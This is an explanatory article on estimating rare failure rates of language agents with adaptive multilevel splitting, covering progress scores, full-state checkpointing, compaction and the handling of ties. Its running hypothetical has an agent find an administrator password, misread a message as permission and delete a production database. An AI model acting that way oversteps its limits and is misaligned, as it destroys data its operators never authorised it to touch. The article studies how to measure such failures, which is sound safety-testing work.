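# Estimating rare failures of language agents by splitting runs with an imperfect progress score

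## Why rare agent failures are hard to count, and how splitting helps

Splitting is a method for estimating the probability of an event that almost never occurs in ordinary simulation. It copies the runs that have moved some way towards the event, lets the copies continue at random, and corrects the final count for the copying. The method began with nuclear shielding in the 1940s and has since spread to telecommunication networks, air traffic and molecular dynamics. Testers can use it to estimate the probability of language agent failures that would otherwise take millions of runs to observe.

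A language agent is a language model connected to tools. A run is one complete episode on a task, and it proceeds in turns. The model first reads the task and samples some text, which may contain a tool call, such as a command to execute, a file to edit, or a request to an outside service. The environment (the machine, its files, outside services, and sometimes a person) carries out the call and returns a result. The call and result go into the run's record, and the model reads this longer record before it samples its next turn. The run stops when the agent finishes the task, fails in the way the tester cares about, or hits a time limit.

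Every step of a run involves chance. A model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on everything already in the record. The environment adds more randomness, such as timeouts and changing search results. So two runs that start from the same prompt diverge, and an odd choice in turn 3 stays in the record and still affects the probabilities in turn 40.

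Suppose the failure in question is that the agent deletes a production database. In any one run this either happens or it doesn't, and *p* is the probability that it does. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, use the same example to explain why even a tiny *p* matters: with more than a billion people running agents at once, a failure probability of one in a billion can still produce many failures. They also separate *p* from what red teams look for. A red team searches for inputs that make a model misbehave, and finding such an input does not establish how often the model misbehaves. Here the task and the prompt stay fixed, and *p* describes only the chance within the run. (A tester who wants an average over many tasks can draw the task at random as the first step of each run.)

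### The price of direct sampling

The obvious way to estimate *p* is direct sampling: start *N* independent runs, count the failures, and divide by *N*. Each run contributes a 1 with probability *p* and a 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The average of *N* such runs has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. What matters for a small probability is the error relative to *p* itself, so take the square root and divide by *p*:

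$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}$$

*Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) gives the number of runs *N* needed for a relative error δ as about 1/(*p*δ²), where *p* is the failure probability. If *p* is one in a million, an error of 10% requires about 100 million runs. The expected number of failures is *Np*, so an error of 10% requires about 100 observed failures, however rare the failure is.

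At ten cents a run, 100 million runs would cost ten million dollars, for one task and one version of the agent. If the true failure rate is one in a million, a test of 10,000 runs has a 99% chance of producing no failures, and even a million runs have a 37% chance of producing none. Zero failures in 10,000 runs would rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the true rate.

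A major advantage of direct sampling, which Beck and Zuev stress, is that its error depends only on *N* and *p*, not on how long the runs are, how many tools the agent has or how complicated the set of failing runs is. For a failure that happens once in 100 runs, 10,000 runs give the same 10% error, so direct sampling is good enough. Splitting exploits this by replacing one estimate of a one-in-a-million probability with several estimates of probabilities of one in a hundred or one in ten.

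### A small probability as a product of larger ones

Suppose that the agent can delete the production database only after it has obtained write access to it and has then written a script with a destructive command in it. Call the event that a run gets as far as write access *D*₁, the event that it goes on to write the script *D*₂, and the deletion itself *F*. Then

$$p = P(D_1)\; P(D_2 \mid D_1)\; P(F \mid D_2)$$

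where the bar means "given that". This identity is exact. It does not assume that the three steps are independent; it needs only nesting, so that every run in *F* also belongs to *D*₂ and every run in *D*₂ also belongs to *D*₁. If each factor is 1 in 100, the product is one in a million.

Estimating the first factor is easy, since it takes only ordinary runs. The difficulty lies in the second, because it calls for many runs that already have write access, and those are scarce. Splitting gets them by copying. The tester takes the few runs that reached *D*₁, makes clones of each at the moment it got there, and lets every clone continue with fresh randomness. The same trick at *D*₂ supplies the starting points for the last stage. With 1,000 starts at each stage, the results might look like this:

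| Stage | Starts | Weight of each start | Starts that complete the stage | Estimated factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt to write access | 1,000 runs | 1/1,000 | 10 | 0.010 |
| From write access to the script | 1,000 clones | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 12 | 0.012 |
| From the script to the deletion | 1,000 clones | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 8 | 0.008 |

Multiplying the factors gives 0.010 × 0.012 × 0.008 = 9.6 × 10⁻⁷. Adding the weights of the failed runs gives the same number. The 10 runs that got write access have a hundredth of the total weight, which is split equally among their 1,000 clones. The 8 failures at the end each have a weight of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, for a sum of 9.6 × 10⁻⁷. Without the weights, the estimate of *p* would be 8 failures in 3,000 starts, which is far too high because it ignores the copying.

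How precise is this? L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin (2006), in *Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation*, work out an idealised case with *m* stages, *n* starts at each, the same conditional probability *q* at every stage, and independent estimates of the factors. Dividing their variance by the square of the true probability gives

$$(\text{relative error})^2 = \left(1 + \frac{1-q}{nq}\right)^m - 1 \approx \frac{m(1-q)}{nq}$$

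For the example in the table (*m* = 3, *q* = 0.01, *n* = 1,000), the relative error is 57%. That is a crude estimate, but 3,000 direct runs would show no failures 99.7% of the time. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 30,000 starts per stage, or 90,000 in total, compared with 100 million direct runs. The clones are also shorter than full runs because they skip everything before the point of copying. Smaller steps reduce the total further, to roughly 33,000 starts with six stages of 1 in 10 each. L'Ecuyer and colleagues find that, when the work at each stage is also counted, the best conditional probability per stage in this idealised setting is *e*⁻², or about 0.135. A one-in-a-million failure would then need about seven stages.

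In their own, more extreme example, an event has probability 10⁻²⁰. Splitting into twenty stages with 1,000 starts each would estimate that probability with a relative error of about 42%. Direct sampling would need more than 10²⁰ runs to match that.

These figures are close to a best case, and L'Ecuyer and colleagues call the setting unrealistic. In practice, the estimates of the factors are not independent, and equal steps are hard to arrange. In the second row of the table, all 1,000 clones descend from 10 runs. This does little harm if those 10 had much the same chance of going on to write the script. But if one of them had nearly all the chance, the estimate depends heavily on whether that run happened to be among the 10.

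### From particles to queues

Splitting came from efforts to estimate how much radiation penetrates a shield. Most simulated particles bounce back or stop inside the material, so a straightforward simulation spends nearly all its computation on particles that never get through. Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris described a remedy in *Monte Carlo method* (1951), the proceedings of a 1949 symposium, edited by Householder, Forsythe and Germond. *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1999) quotes their scheme, in which a particle that enters a more important region becomes two particles, each with half the original weight. The two then move independently. The table above uses the same bookkeeping, with a hundred or so copies instead of two.

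Kahn and Mann (1957), in *Monte Carlo*, credit the idea of splitting and its name to John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam. Their paper pairs splitting with "Russian roulette", which randomly removes some unpromising particles and gives the survivors extra weight to compensate. In 1970 A. J. Bayes applied splitting to queues but called it importance sampling, which is the name of a different method. Manuel and José Villén-Altamirano developed a version for telecommunications in 1991 under the name RESTART. By 2006, as L'Ecuyer and colleagues report, others had used splitting to estimate how often two aircraft would come too close to each other in a model where the aircraft are responsible for their own separation. Particle transport remained the main use.

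### Why not just make the failure more likely?

Importance sampling, the main alternative, makes the failure more common by changing the probabilities and then corrects for the change. Kahn and Mann explain the difference with dice. The chance of throwing a total of three with two fair dice is 1/18. If both dice are loaded so that a one and a two each come up a third of the time, twice as often as with fair dice, a total of three appears in 2/9 of throws. That is four times too often, so the importance sampler multiplies the observed share by 1/4. Splitting leaves the dice fair. If the first die shows a three or more, the total can't be three, so the splitter doesn't throw the second. If it shows a one or a two, the splitter can throw the second die several times, dividing the weight among those throws.

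In a language model, loading the dice means altering the distribution from which the model samples its text. Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, do this by creating unsafe versions of the model under test, and Yang and colleagues do it by training small changes to the model's weights. Either way, each sampled output must then be weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. That ratio is a product with one term for every token, and Yang and colleagues point out that even modest differences at single tokens can compound over a long output, until a few samples carry almost all of the weight. The sample may also miss a route to failure entirely if the original model takes it but the altered model seldom does.

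With splitting, every token comes from the original model and every tool result from the ordinary environment, so the tester has no ratio to compute and doesn't need access to token probabilities. Kahn and Mann recommended splitting for cases where nobody can write down the sampling distribution and samples come from some complicated process. An agent working in a live file system fits this description well. But this is a weaker argument for splitting than it seems, because the environment's unknown probabilities cancel out of the ratio if the tester alters only the model.

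Splitting instead requires the ability to save a run partway through and restart it from that point. It also relies on some runs making progress by chance, which it can then copy. If the agent goes from ordinary behaviour to deletion in a single turn, and nothing earlier distinguishes the runs that will do so, splitting has nothing useful to copy, and importance sampling may well be the better choice.

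### Scores, levels and the committor

The milestones in the database example were obvious, but in general a program needs a number to decide which runs to copy. The program computes this number, called a progress score, from the run so far, and it should show how close the run is to failure. It might be a count of completed steps, a rating from a second model that reads the record, or a quantity calculated from the model's internal activations. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to activations, but for random inputs to a model with deterministic output, which is a different problem from an agent's run. Writers on simulation often call the score an importance function, and chemists who simulate molecules call it a reaction coordinate. A level is a threshold of the score, and the maximum level of a run is the highest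 score it reaches before it stops. A run that jumps over a level in one turn still counts as having reached it. A clone is a new run that copies another up to a chosen turn, usually the turn at which the original first reached a level, and continues from there with fresh randomness.

The ideal progress score is the committor, which is the probability that a run will end in the failure given its full current state, meaning everything that affects the odds of its future. In the example, the committor starts at one in a million. It averages 1 in 10,000 among runs that have just obtained write access and 1 in 100 among those that have just written the script, and it is 1 once the database is gone. Nobody can use the committor directly, because its value at the start of the run is *p*, the quantity we are trying to estimate. Enumerating every possible continuation is also impractical. Yang and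 colleagues note that even GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, has about 10⁴⁷ possible outputs of only ten tokens. Every practical progress score is therefore a substitute for the committor, and some are poor substitutes.

The main families of splitting differ in how they decide when to copy a run. Fixed-level splitting uses thresholds that the tester chooses before any run starts. Adaptive multilevel splitting sets each threshold from the maximum level that each current run has reached. *Adaptive Particle Techniques and Rare Event Estimation* (Cérou and Guyader, 2007) proposed it for systems too complex for anyone to place the levels in advance. Weighted ensemble sorts the runs into bins at short time intervals, splits runs that arrive in new bins, and randomly thins out crowded bins while keeping the total weight at one. *The "weighted ensemble" path sampling method is statistically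 exact* (2008) analyses this procedure, which came from Huber and Kim.

An estimator is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the whole algorithm equals the true probability, *p*. Any single estimate can still be far from *p*. For example, an algorithm that returned zero in 999 of every 1,000 repetitions and 1,000 times *p* in the other would be unbiased but nearly useless.

A splitting estimate for a language agent needs to be correct on average and precise enough to use. In *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2018) proved that a careful implementation of the adaptive method is unbiased for any progress score and any number of runs. A bad score therefore makes the estimate less precise and increases computing time, but does not bias it. However, their proof for simulated paths applies to Markov chains, in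 which the present state determines the probabilities of everything that comes next, and it isn't obvious that an agent that acts on its whole history meets this condition.

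## The full state of an agent whose behaviour depends on its history

Whether an agent's run is a Markov chain depends on what we count as its present state. A random process *X*₀, *X*₁, *X*₂, … has the Markov property if, once we know the present value, the earlier values add nothing to our prediction of the next one:

$$P(X_{t+1} \mid X_0, \dots, X_t) = P(X_{t+1} \mid X_t)$$

Suppose we describe a coding agent by a short summary, such as "step 4, tests failing". Two runs can share this summary but have very different prospects. In one run, the tests passed at step 3 and broke after the agent's last edit, so the agent will probably undo the edit. In the other, the tests have failed from the start, and the agent will probably keep debugging. The summary at step 3 therefore helps predict step 5 even when we know the summary at step 4, so the sequence of summaries is not a Markov chain.

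### Why the whole history is enough

Now let the state include everything on which the next turn can depend. Write *C*ₜ for the context, meaning the text that the model reads before its next turn. Write *M*ₜ for any memory that the scaffold (the program that calls the model and carries out its tool calls) keeps elsewhere, and *E*ₜ for the environment, including its clocks. The full state is *X*ₜ = (*C*ₜ, *M*ₜ, *E*ₜ), and a turn goes as follows:

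1. The model samples an action *a* with probability π(*a* | *C*ₜ, *M*ₜ).
2. The environment returns a result *o* and moves to its next condition, with probability *K*(*o*, *E*ₜ₊₁ | *E*ₜ, *a*).
3. The scaffold updates the context and memory, with probability *G*(*C*ₜ₊₁, *M*ₜ₊₁ | *C*ₜ, *M*ₜ, *a*, *o*). Usually it just appends *a* and *o* to the context.

Multiplying these probabilities and adding up over all actions and results gives

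$$P(X_{t+1} \mid X_0, \dots, X_t) = \sum_{a,\,o} \pi(a \mid C_t, M_t)\; K(o, E_{t+1} \mid E_t, a)\; G(C_{t+1}, M_{t+1} \mid C_t, M_t, a, o)$$

The right-hand side depends on the past only through *X*ₜ, which is the Markov property. The argument holds however the model works, provided that each step depends only on *X*ₜ and fresh randomness.

In the simple text generators described in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026), the current context fixes the distribution of the next token, and appending that token and dropping the oldest one gives the next context. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) points out that the context windows can form a Markov chain even when the individual tokens do not.

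Including the history in the state makes the number of possible states enormous. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) defines the state space of a model with a window of *K* tokens as all possible sequences of that length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million, there are about 10 to the power of five million such sequences. Any method that has to tabulate the states or visit them repeatedly would be infeasible. Splitting only has to continue from a state that some run has already reached. The unbiasedness theorem of Bréhier and colleagues puts almost no restriction on what a state may be, so it can be a long transcript together with the contents of a disk.

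The result is easy to obtain, since any random process becomes Markov if we define its state as its entire past. It is harder to find everything outside the transcript that can affect the next turn, all of which the tester will have to save and restore.

### Context, clocks and hidden variables

People call a process "non-Markovian" for several reasons, and each needs a different fix. Often they mean that it depends on earlier context. For an agent, this is the easy case, because the state can include a record of that context.

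Dependence on elapsed time is easier to overlook. A login may expire after an hour, a request may time out after 30 seconds, and the run has a time limit. Two runs with identical transcripts can have different futures if one has two minutes left and the other two hours. The state must therefore include the time left on each of these limits.

Hidden variables affect the rest of a run but appear nowhere in the transcript. Examples include the state of a half-finished background job and the random seed of a simulated web service. Finkel, Webber and colleagues (2021) note in *Learning forecasts of rare stratospheric transitions from short simulations* that unobserved variables can make a system non-Markovian, and that adding past observations to the state reduces the problem. A long transcript helps in the same way because it contains clues about the hidden variables. But to continue a run correctly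 from the transcript alone, the tester would have to sample the hidden variables from their distribution given the whole transcript. That is rarely feasible, so saving the variables themselves is usually better.

Reliability engineers have dealt with the clock problem for years. *Rare event simulation for non-Markovian repairable fault trees* (Budde, Biagi and colleagues, 2019) applies splitting to systems whose components fail and are repaired. Each component has a clock, which starts at a random value and counts down to the next failure or repair. If these times follow an exponential distribution, an old component is no more likely to fail tomorrow than a new one, so the state can omit the clock values. With any other distribution, a list of which components are working is not a Markov state.

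The solution is to include the clocks in the state. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and Carnevali, 2026) defines a state as a location (roughly, which components are working) together with the remaining time on every active timer. In its toy example, a backup power supply fails after 9.8 to 12 units of time, and its repair takes at most 0.1. The electricity grid fails after 18 to 20. The system goes down only if the backup fails first and the grid then fails before the repair is finished. Two states can have the same location, with everything working, but differ in how many events it takes to bring the system down. If the timers start at 9.9 for the backup and 19.9 for the grid, four events can be enough. If they start at 9.9 and 18.4, it takes at least 14.

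Dengler and colleagues also show that elapsed times work as well as remaining times. If the backup has run for 11 units, its remaining time is uniform between 0 and 1, and the simulator can draw a new value from that range without changing the probability of any future. Redrawing a hidden variable in this way is hard for an agent's environment, but it works here because the engineer knows the distribution. The time left until the end of the simulation is fixed rather than random, so the simulator has to keep it unchanged. An agent's time limit belongs in the state for the same reason.

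### What to restore and what to score

The restart state is what the tester saves and restores when copying a run. It must equal the full state, because restoring less will generally bias the estimate. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) sets the same requirement for simulated networks. When a run reaches a level, the algorithm stores a checkpoint with all the simulator state needed to restart the run.

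The scoring state is the part or summary of the full state used to compute the progress score. It can be as crude as the tester likes. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) separates the scoring state from the full state when applying weighted ensemble to single responses without tools. Every copy continues from all the tokens generated so far. The method uses a rating of the text, or a reading of the model's internal activations, only to assign each partial response to a bin.

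How much does a summary reveal about the chance of failure? Write *q*(*x*) for the committor at the full state *x*, and φ(*x*) for the summary that the score reads. The projected committor is the average committor over all the histories that share a summary *s*:

$$h(s) = E\left[\,q(X) \mid \varphi(X) = s\,\right]$$

The average is over ordinary runs, each at the moment it is scored. The moment matters because runs that got write access one turn ago and runs that got it 20 turns ago without doing harm may have the same summary, but they are different mixtures of dangerous and harmless histories.

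*Reactive Flux Matching* (2026) states that if we observe a system only through a reduced set of variables, its committor is usually not a function of those variables alone. Finkel and colleagues explain that the projected committor approximates it with the smallest mean squared error of any function of the summary. The variance of *q* among histories with the same summary measures what the summary misses. They computed both quantities for a 75-variable model of the polar vortex, a ring of strong winds that sometimes breaks down in winter. When the wind at an altitude of 30 km is 38 metres per second, the projected committor for a breakdown is 0.5. Adding a second variable, the flow of heat carried by atmospheric waves, separates cases with a committor of 0.31 from cases with 0.73 at that same wind speed. As a check, they started 100 simulations from one point of each kind, and the vortex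 broke down in 28% and 68% of them, respectively.

Simulating the summary by itself requires an approximation. *Effective Dynamics and Transition Pathways from Koopman-Inspired Neural Learning of Collective Variables* (2026) describes the two usual ones, adding memory terms or averaging over what the summary leaves out. Splitting needs neither, because the copied runs continue in the full system and the summary only helps decide which runs to copy.

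### The password example

The rest of the discussion uses the following example. An agent is repairing a broken deployment, and the failure is again that it deletes the production database. In 1% of runs, it finds an administrator password in a configuration file. In 10% of those runs, the agent has earlier misread a message as permission to change the production system and has written this into its plan. The probability that it then deletes the database is 0.1 in these runs and 0.001 in the other 90%. If the agent never finds the password, it never deletes the database.

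| Runs that found the password | Share of all runs | Committor | Contribution to the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message misread as permission | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ |
| No misreading | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.09 × 10⁻⁴ |

The true failure rate is the sum of the last column, 1.09 in 10,000. Only one run in 1,000 has the misreading, but these runs produce 92% of the failures.

Suppose that the progress score records only whether the agent has found the password. Its projected committor is then 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0109 for every run that has found it. This is about 11 times too high for nine of those runs out of ten, and about 9 times too low for the tenth. The error will make the estimate less precise, but the estimate can still be right on average even if the score doesn't detect the misreading, because a clone that receives the whole transcript receives the misreading along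 with the password.

### Compaction, notes and simulated users

Long runs outgrow the context window, so an agent can't always keep its whole transcript. Most scaffolds then use compaction, in which the model summarises its work so far and the summary replaces the older messages. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes the rebuilt context as the system prompt, the summary and the last few turns (two by default). The model samples the summary at random, as it does any other text. The proof above still holds, because the scaffold's update in step 3 may be random.

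After compaction, the discarded messages are no longer part of the full state, unless a copy survives in the memory or the environment. They affect the future only through the summary and whatever else they left behind. When Li and colleagues kept the working agent fixed and changed only the model that wrote the summaries, the success rate on a set of coding tasks ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%. Clones copied just after a compaction start with the same committor, but those copied just before it may receive different summaries and end up with different committors.

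For rare failures, compaction is most worrying when it drops prohibitions. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93. In 44 real coding sessions, the next summary dropped 37% of the users' instructions about what not to do or touch, but only 6% of their feature requirements. A run's committor can therefore jump at a compaction even though its progress on the task looks unchanged.

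A summary can also make an error harder to correct. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) observes that, after compaction, an agent cannot tell a plan the summariser wrote from a fact the environment established. In the password example, the summary might keep "user approved changes to production" and drop the message that the agent misread. The full state then contains the false approval but not the evidence against it. The tester's log still has the original message, which the progress score may use, but a clone must restart from the compacted context.

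The full state includes files that the agent can reread. One method that Salle and colleagues tested saves the old context to disk before each compaction and includes the file's location in the summary, so the old messages remain in the full state as part of the environment. Notes that an agent keeps for itself are also part of the state. Even if the transcript shows every word that the agent wrote in them, another program may have changed the file since, and the agent will act on the file's current contents.

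A simulated user (a second model that plays the person) is also part of the environment. In the business tasks of *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a single model call produces each user reply after the opening request, given a fixed description of the user and the part of the conversation that the user could see. For this simulator, the tester needs to save only the transcript and the description. But the simulators in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) write down private thoughts and ratings of the agent's latest answer before they reply. If a simulator rereads these notes in later turns, they belong to the full state even though the agent never sees them. The definition also applies to a human user, but nobody can copy a person's memory, so the tester has to use a simulator instead. The tester then estimates how often the agent fails with that simulator.

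## How adaptive multilevel splitting works, step by step

Once a tester can save and restore an agent's full state, adaptive multilevel splitting requires a progress score, a number of runs *N*, and a number *k* between 1 and *N* − 1. In each round, the algorithm discards at least *k* of the runs that got least far and replaces them with clones of runs that got further. *Analysis of the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting method* (Lopes and Lelièvre, 2018) describes the steps for molecules, and Bréhier and colleagues describe them for Markov chains in general. Both descriptions apply to agents with little change beyond the terminology.

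The tester also chooses a final level that the score of every failing run must exceed. Lopes and Lelièvre ensure this by setting the score to infinity as soon as the target event happens, and the tester can do the same when the agent fails. The score needs no other property for the algorithm to run correctly.

### The algorithm

1. Start *N* independent runs and let each continue until it succeeds, fails or reaches the time limit. Give each run a weight of 1/*N*. Record its score at every turn and its maximum level.
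2. Sort the current runs by maximum level and set the threshold *Z* to the *k*-th smallest.
3. Stop if *Z* is above the final level, or if no current run has a maximum level above *Z*.
4. Retire every run whose maximum level is at or below *Z*. Call the number of retired runs *K*. It is at least *k*, and larger if several runs tie at the threshold.
5. For each retired run, pick one of the *N* − *K* survivors at random, with equal probabilities and allowing repeats. Clone it up to its first turn with a score strictly above *Z*, and let the clone continue with fresh randomness until it ends.
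6. Multiply the weight of each survivor by (*N* − *K*)/*N*, and give every new clone the same weight. The survivors and clones are now the *N* current runs. Return to step 2.

Suppose that the algorithm stops after *Q* rounds of replacement, that it retired *K*₁, *K*₂, …, *K*_Q runs in those rounds, and that *r* of the current runs at the end are failures. The estimate of the failure probability is

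$$\hat p = \frac{N-K_1}{N}\cdot\frac{N-K_2}{N}\cdots\frac{N-K_Q}{N}\cdot\frac{r}{N}$$

Each factor except the last is the share of runs that passed a threshold, out of those that had passed the previous one. The last factor is the share of current runs that failed, which is needed because a run can pass the final level without failing. In one repetition that Bréhier and colleagues plot, all 20 simulated paths had passed the final level but only 6 had reached the target, so the last factor was 0.3.

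The weight rule in step 6 keeps the total weight constant. Each survivor becomes *N*/(*N* − *K*) runs on average, counting itself, and the algorithm divides its weight by that number. Bréhier and colleagues use a general form of this rule, which divides each survivor's weight by the expected number of runs it becomes. A tester may therefore copy some survivors more often than others, for example because they took an unusual route.

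A retired run keeps the weight it had when it retired. The weights of all the runs, retired and current, therefore add up to one, and the tester can use them to estimate things other than failure. For example, to estimate how often the agent asks a person for permission, the tester adds the weights of all the runs in which the agent asked. To estimate only the failure probability, the tester needs just the current runs at the end and can delete each run when it retires.

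In step 5, a clone always starts at a turn where its parent reached a new highest score, so only those turns need saving, as Lopes and Lelièvre point out. If the judge gives whole numbers from 1 to 10, each run needs at most ten snapshots, however long it is. Lopes and Lelièvre also compute the score only once every several simulation steps, which amounts to applying the algorithm to a process observed less often. A tester with an expensive judge can likewise score only every fifth turn, provided that clones start only at scored turns.

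The time limit needs no special treatment if the clocks are part of the full state. *Computing return times or return periods with rare event algorithms* (2017) adapts the method to paths of fixed duration and lets the score depend on both time and state. For an agent, the same progress could then receive a lower score with two minutes left than with two hours left.

Parulekar and Liu's method for a model's internal activations has similar thresholds and factors but a different step 5. It copies a set of activations and makes small random changes to the copy, rejecting any change that takes it below the threshold. These changes follow a fitted approximation to the distribution of activations, so any error in the fit affects the estimate. Cloning an agent doesn't require this approximation, because continuing from a saved state already samples from the right distribution.

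### Five runs worked by hand

Suppose a judge model scores an agent after every turn, from 1 to 10, on how close it is to deleting the production database. The score is 10 only if the database is gone. The tester sets *N* = 5, *k* = 1 and the final level at 7. The first five runs have maximum levels of 2, 3, 3, 5 and 7. None of them failed, so direct sampling with these runs would estimate the failure probability as zero.

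In the first round the threshold is 2, and only one run retires. A clone of a randomly chosen survivor replaces it, say the run that peaked at 5. If that run's scores were 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 and 4, its first score above 2 came at the third turn. The clone copies the first three turns and then continues with newly sampled turns. Suppose it also peaks at 5. The surviving share is 4/5, so the weight of each current run falls from 0.2 to 0.16.

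In the second round the threshold is 3, and two runs have a maximum score of exactly 3, so both must retire even though *k* is 1. The surviving share is 3/5. The table shows the calculation through to the end, with invented results for the clones.

| Round | Maximum levels at the start | Threshold | Runs retired | Surviving share | New weight | Maximum levels of the clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
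| 1 | 2, 3, 3, 5, 7 | 2 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.16 | 5 |
| 2 | 3, 3, 5, 5, 7 | 3 | 2 | 3/5 | 0.096 | 7, 9 |
| 3 | 5, 5, 7, 7, 9 | 5 | 2 | 3/5 | 0.0576 | 8, 10 |
| 4 | 7, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 7 | 2 | 3/5 | 0.03456 | 8, 10 |

The current runs now have maximum levels of 8, 8, 9, 10 and 10. The next threshold would be 8, which is above the final level, so the algorithm stops. Two of the five runs deleted the database, which makes the last factor 2/5:

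$$\hat p = \frac45\cdot\frac35\cdot\frac35\cdot\frac35\cdot\frac25 = 0.069$$

Adding the weights of the two failed runs gives the same answer, 2 × 0.03456.

This estimate is very noisy because it comes from only five runs. If both clones in the last round had stopped at 8, it would have been half as large.

### Why agents produce so many ties

A judge that gives whole numbers from 1 to 10 allows only ten different maximum levels, so among 100 runs, at least ten must share the same one. A finer scale can still produce many ties. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5 to rate answers from 0 to 100, and it used only about 20 different values. When it scored two answers of a similar kind to the same prompt, the scores were equal 66.5% of the time. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) also found frequent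 ties, because the judges' scores bunched near the top of the scale. These judges rated the quality of answers. A danger judge's scores might bunch near the bottom instead, since most turns are harmless, but ties would be just as common.

Bréhier and colleagues explain how cloning can create ties even when the score can take any value. Suppose a run first exceeds the threshold on the turn where it reaches its highest score. A clone copies the run up to and including that turn, so if the clone never scores higher, it has the same maximum score as its parent. Repeated cloning can build up a large group of tied runs this way.

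With a whole-number score, the choice of *k* makes little difference unless *k* is large. Each round discards every run at the lowest remaining value, so the thresholds go up through the whole numbers that the runs reached. The adaptive method then behaves much like fixed-level splitting and shares its weakness when one step is much harder than the others.

Judges are also inconsistent. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* reports that when a judge scored the same response ten times, at least one rating in five differed from the most frequent one. A splitting program should therefore score each turn once, store the result, and give clones the stored scores of the turns they copy. If it scored the copied turns again, a clone that should start above the threshold might score below it.

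### An experiment on mishandled ties

Bréhier and colleagues used a simple process to test how much the treatment of ties matters. A number starts at 1, and each step subtracts 0.1 and adds random noise. The rare event is that the number rises above 1.9 before it falls below 0.1. With more noise, its probability is 3.6 × 10⁻⁴, which they confirmed with 600 million direct simulations. With less noise, it is 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

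They then ran the correct algorithm and two altered versions, both with *k* = 1. The first altered version retired exactly *k* runs in each round, even if others were tied at the threshold, and multiplied the weight by (*N* − *k*)/*N*. The second also retired exactly *k* runs, but it let clones start from a score equal to the threshold as well as above it. They planned six million repetitions for each average.

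| Version | Runs per repetition | Estimate when *p* = 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | Estimate when *p* = 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct algorithm, *k* = 1 | 100 | 3.597 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.205 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Exactly *k* runs retire | 100 | 1.74 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.40 × 10⁻¹² |
| Exactly *k* runs retire, and clones may start at the threshold | 100 | 3.257 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.05 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Exactly *k* runs retire, and clones may start at the threshold | 10 | 2.96 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

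The correct algorithm gave consistent averages with 10, 50, 100 and 200 runs, and with *k* set to 1, 10 or 20. Retiring exactly *k* runs made the estimate of the smaller probability about 86 times too low. Allowing clones to start at the threshold cut the estimate roughly in half. Neither mistake would be visible in the output of a single repetition.

Bréhier and colleagues attribute the low estimates to extra rounds. The same threshold can come up repeatedly, and each time the program multiplies the estimate by another factor below one. Extra rounds cannot fully explain the low estimates from the version that only changed how many runs retire. In the example with five runs, retiring the two runs at 3 one after the other would give 4/5 × 4/5 = 0.64 instead of 3/5 = 0.6, which would make the estimate too high.

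*Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables* (Walter, 2015) makes it easier to separate the effect of ties from the effects of cloning, because its test replaces runs with new ones, drawn until one gets far enough, instead of clones. Of the 300 runs in the test, many tie at the lowest value, and a share of 0.396 exceed it. The program replaces one run at a time and multiplies its estimate by 299/300 each time, as it would if there were no ties. If each replacement must be strictly above the tied value, Walter's formula gives about 181 replacements on average, and the estimated share is about 0.55. If replacements may equal the tied value, it takes about 458, and the estimate falls to about 0.22.

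So a mistake with ties can push the estimate up or down, and this arithmetic does not explain why the version that retired exactly *k* runs gave such a low estimate in the experiment. The table is good evidence that the tie rule matters, but using it to correct a faulty estimate afterwards would be unwise. The safe course is to follow the rule exactly by retiring every run at or below the threshold, using the actual surviving share, and cloning only from runs strictly above the threshold.

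Bréhier and colleagues chose a large time step to make the bias easy to see. As the step shrinks, ties become rarer and the difference between the versions disappears. Someone testing an agent can't rely on small steps, because a single turn may contain a whole tool call and move the score from 3 to 8.

### Extinction

Extinction happens when no current run exceeds the next threshold. If all five runs in the example had peaked at 5, the threshold would be 5, and the algorithm would retire every run and have none left to clone. When this happens, the algorithm stops and the estimate is zero, since no current run has failed.

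Whole-number scores make this more likely. In the password example, the score is yes-or-no and 1% of runs find the password. With 100 runs, the chance that none finds it is 37%. If none does, they all tie at the lowest score and the algorithm ends in the first round. With 1,000 runs, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. Later rounds are riskier than this calculation suggests, because many of the clones share a recent ancestor and may all be stuck in the same way.

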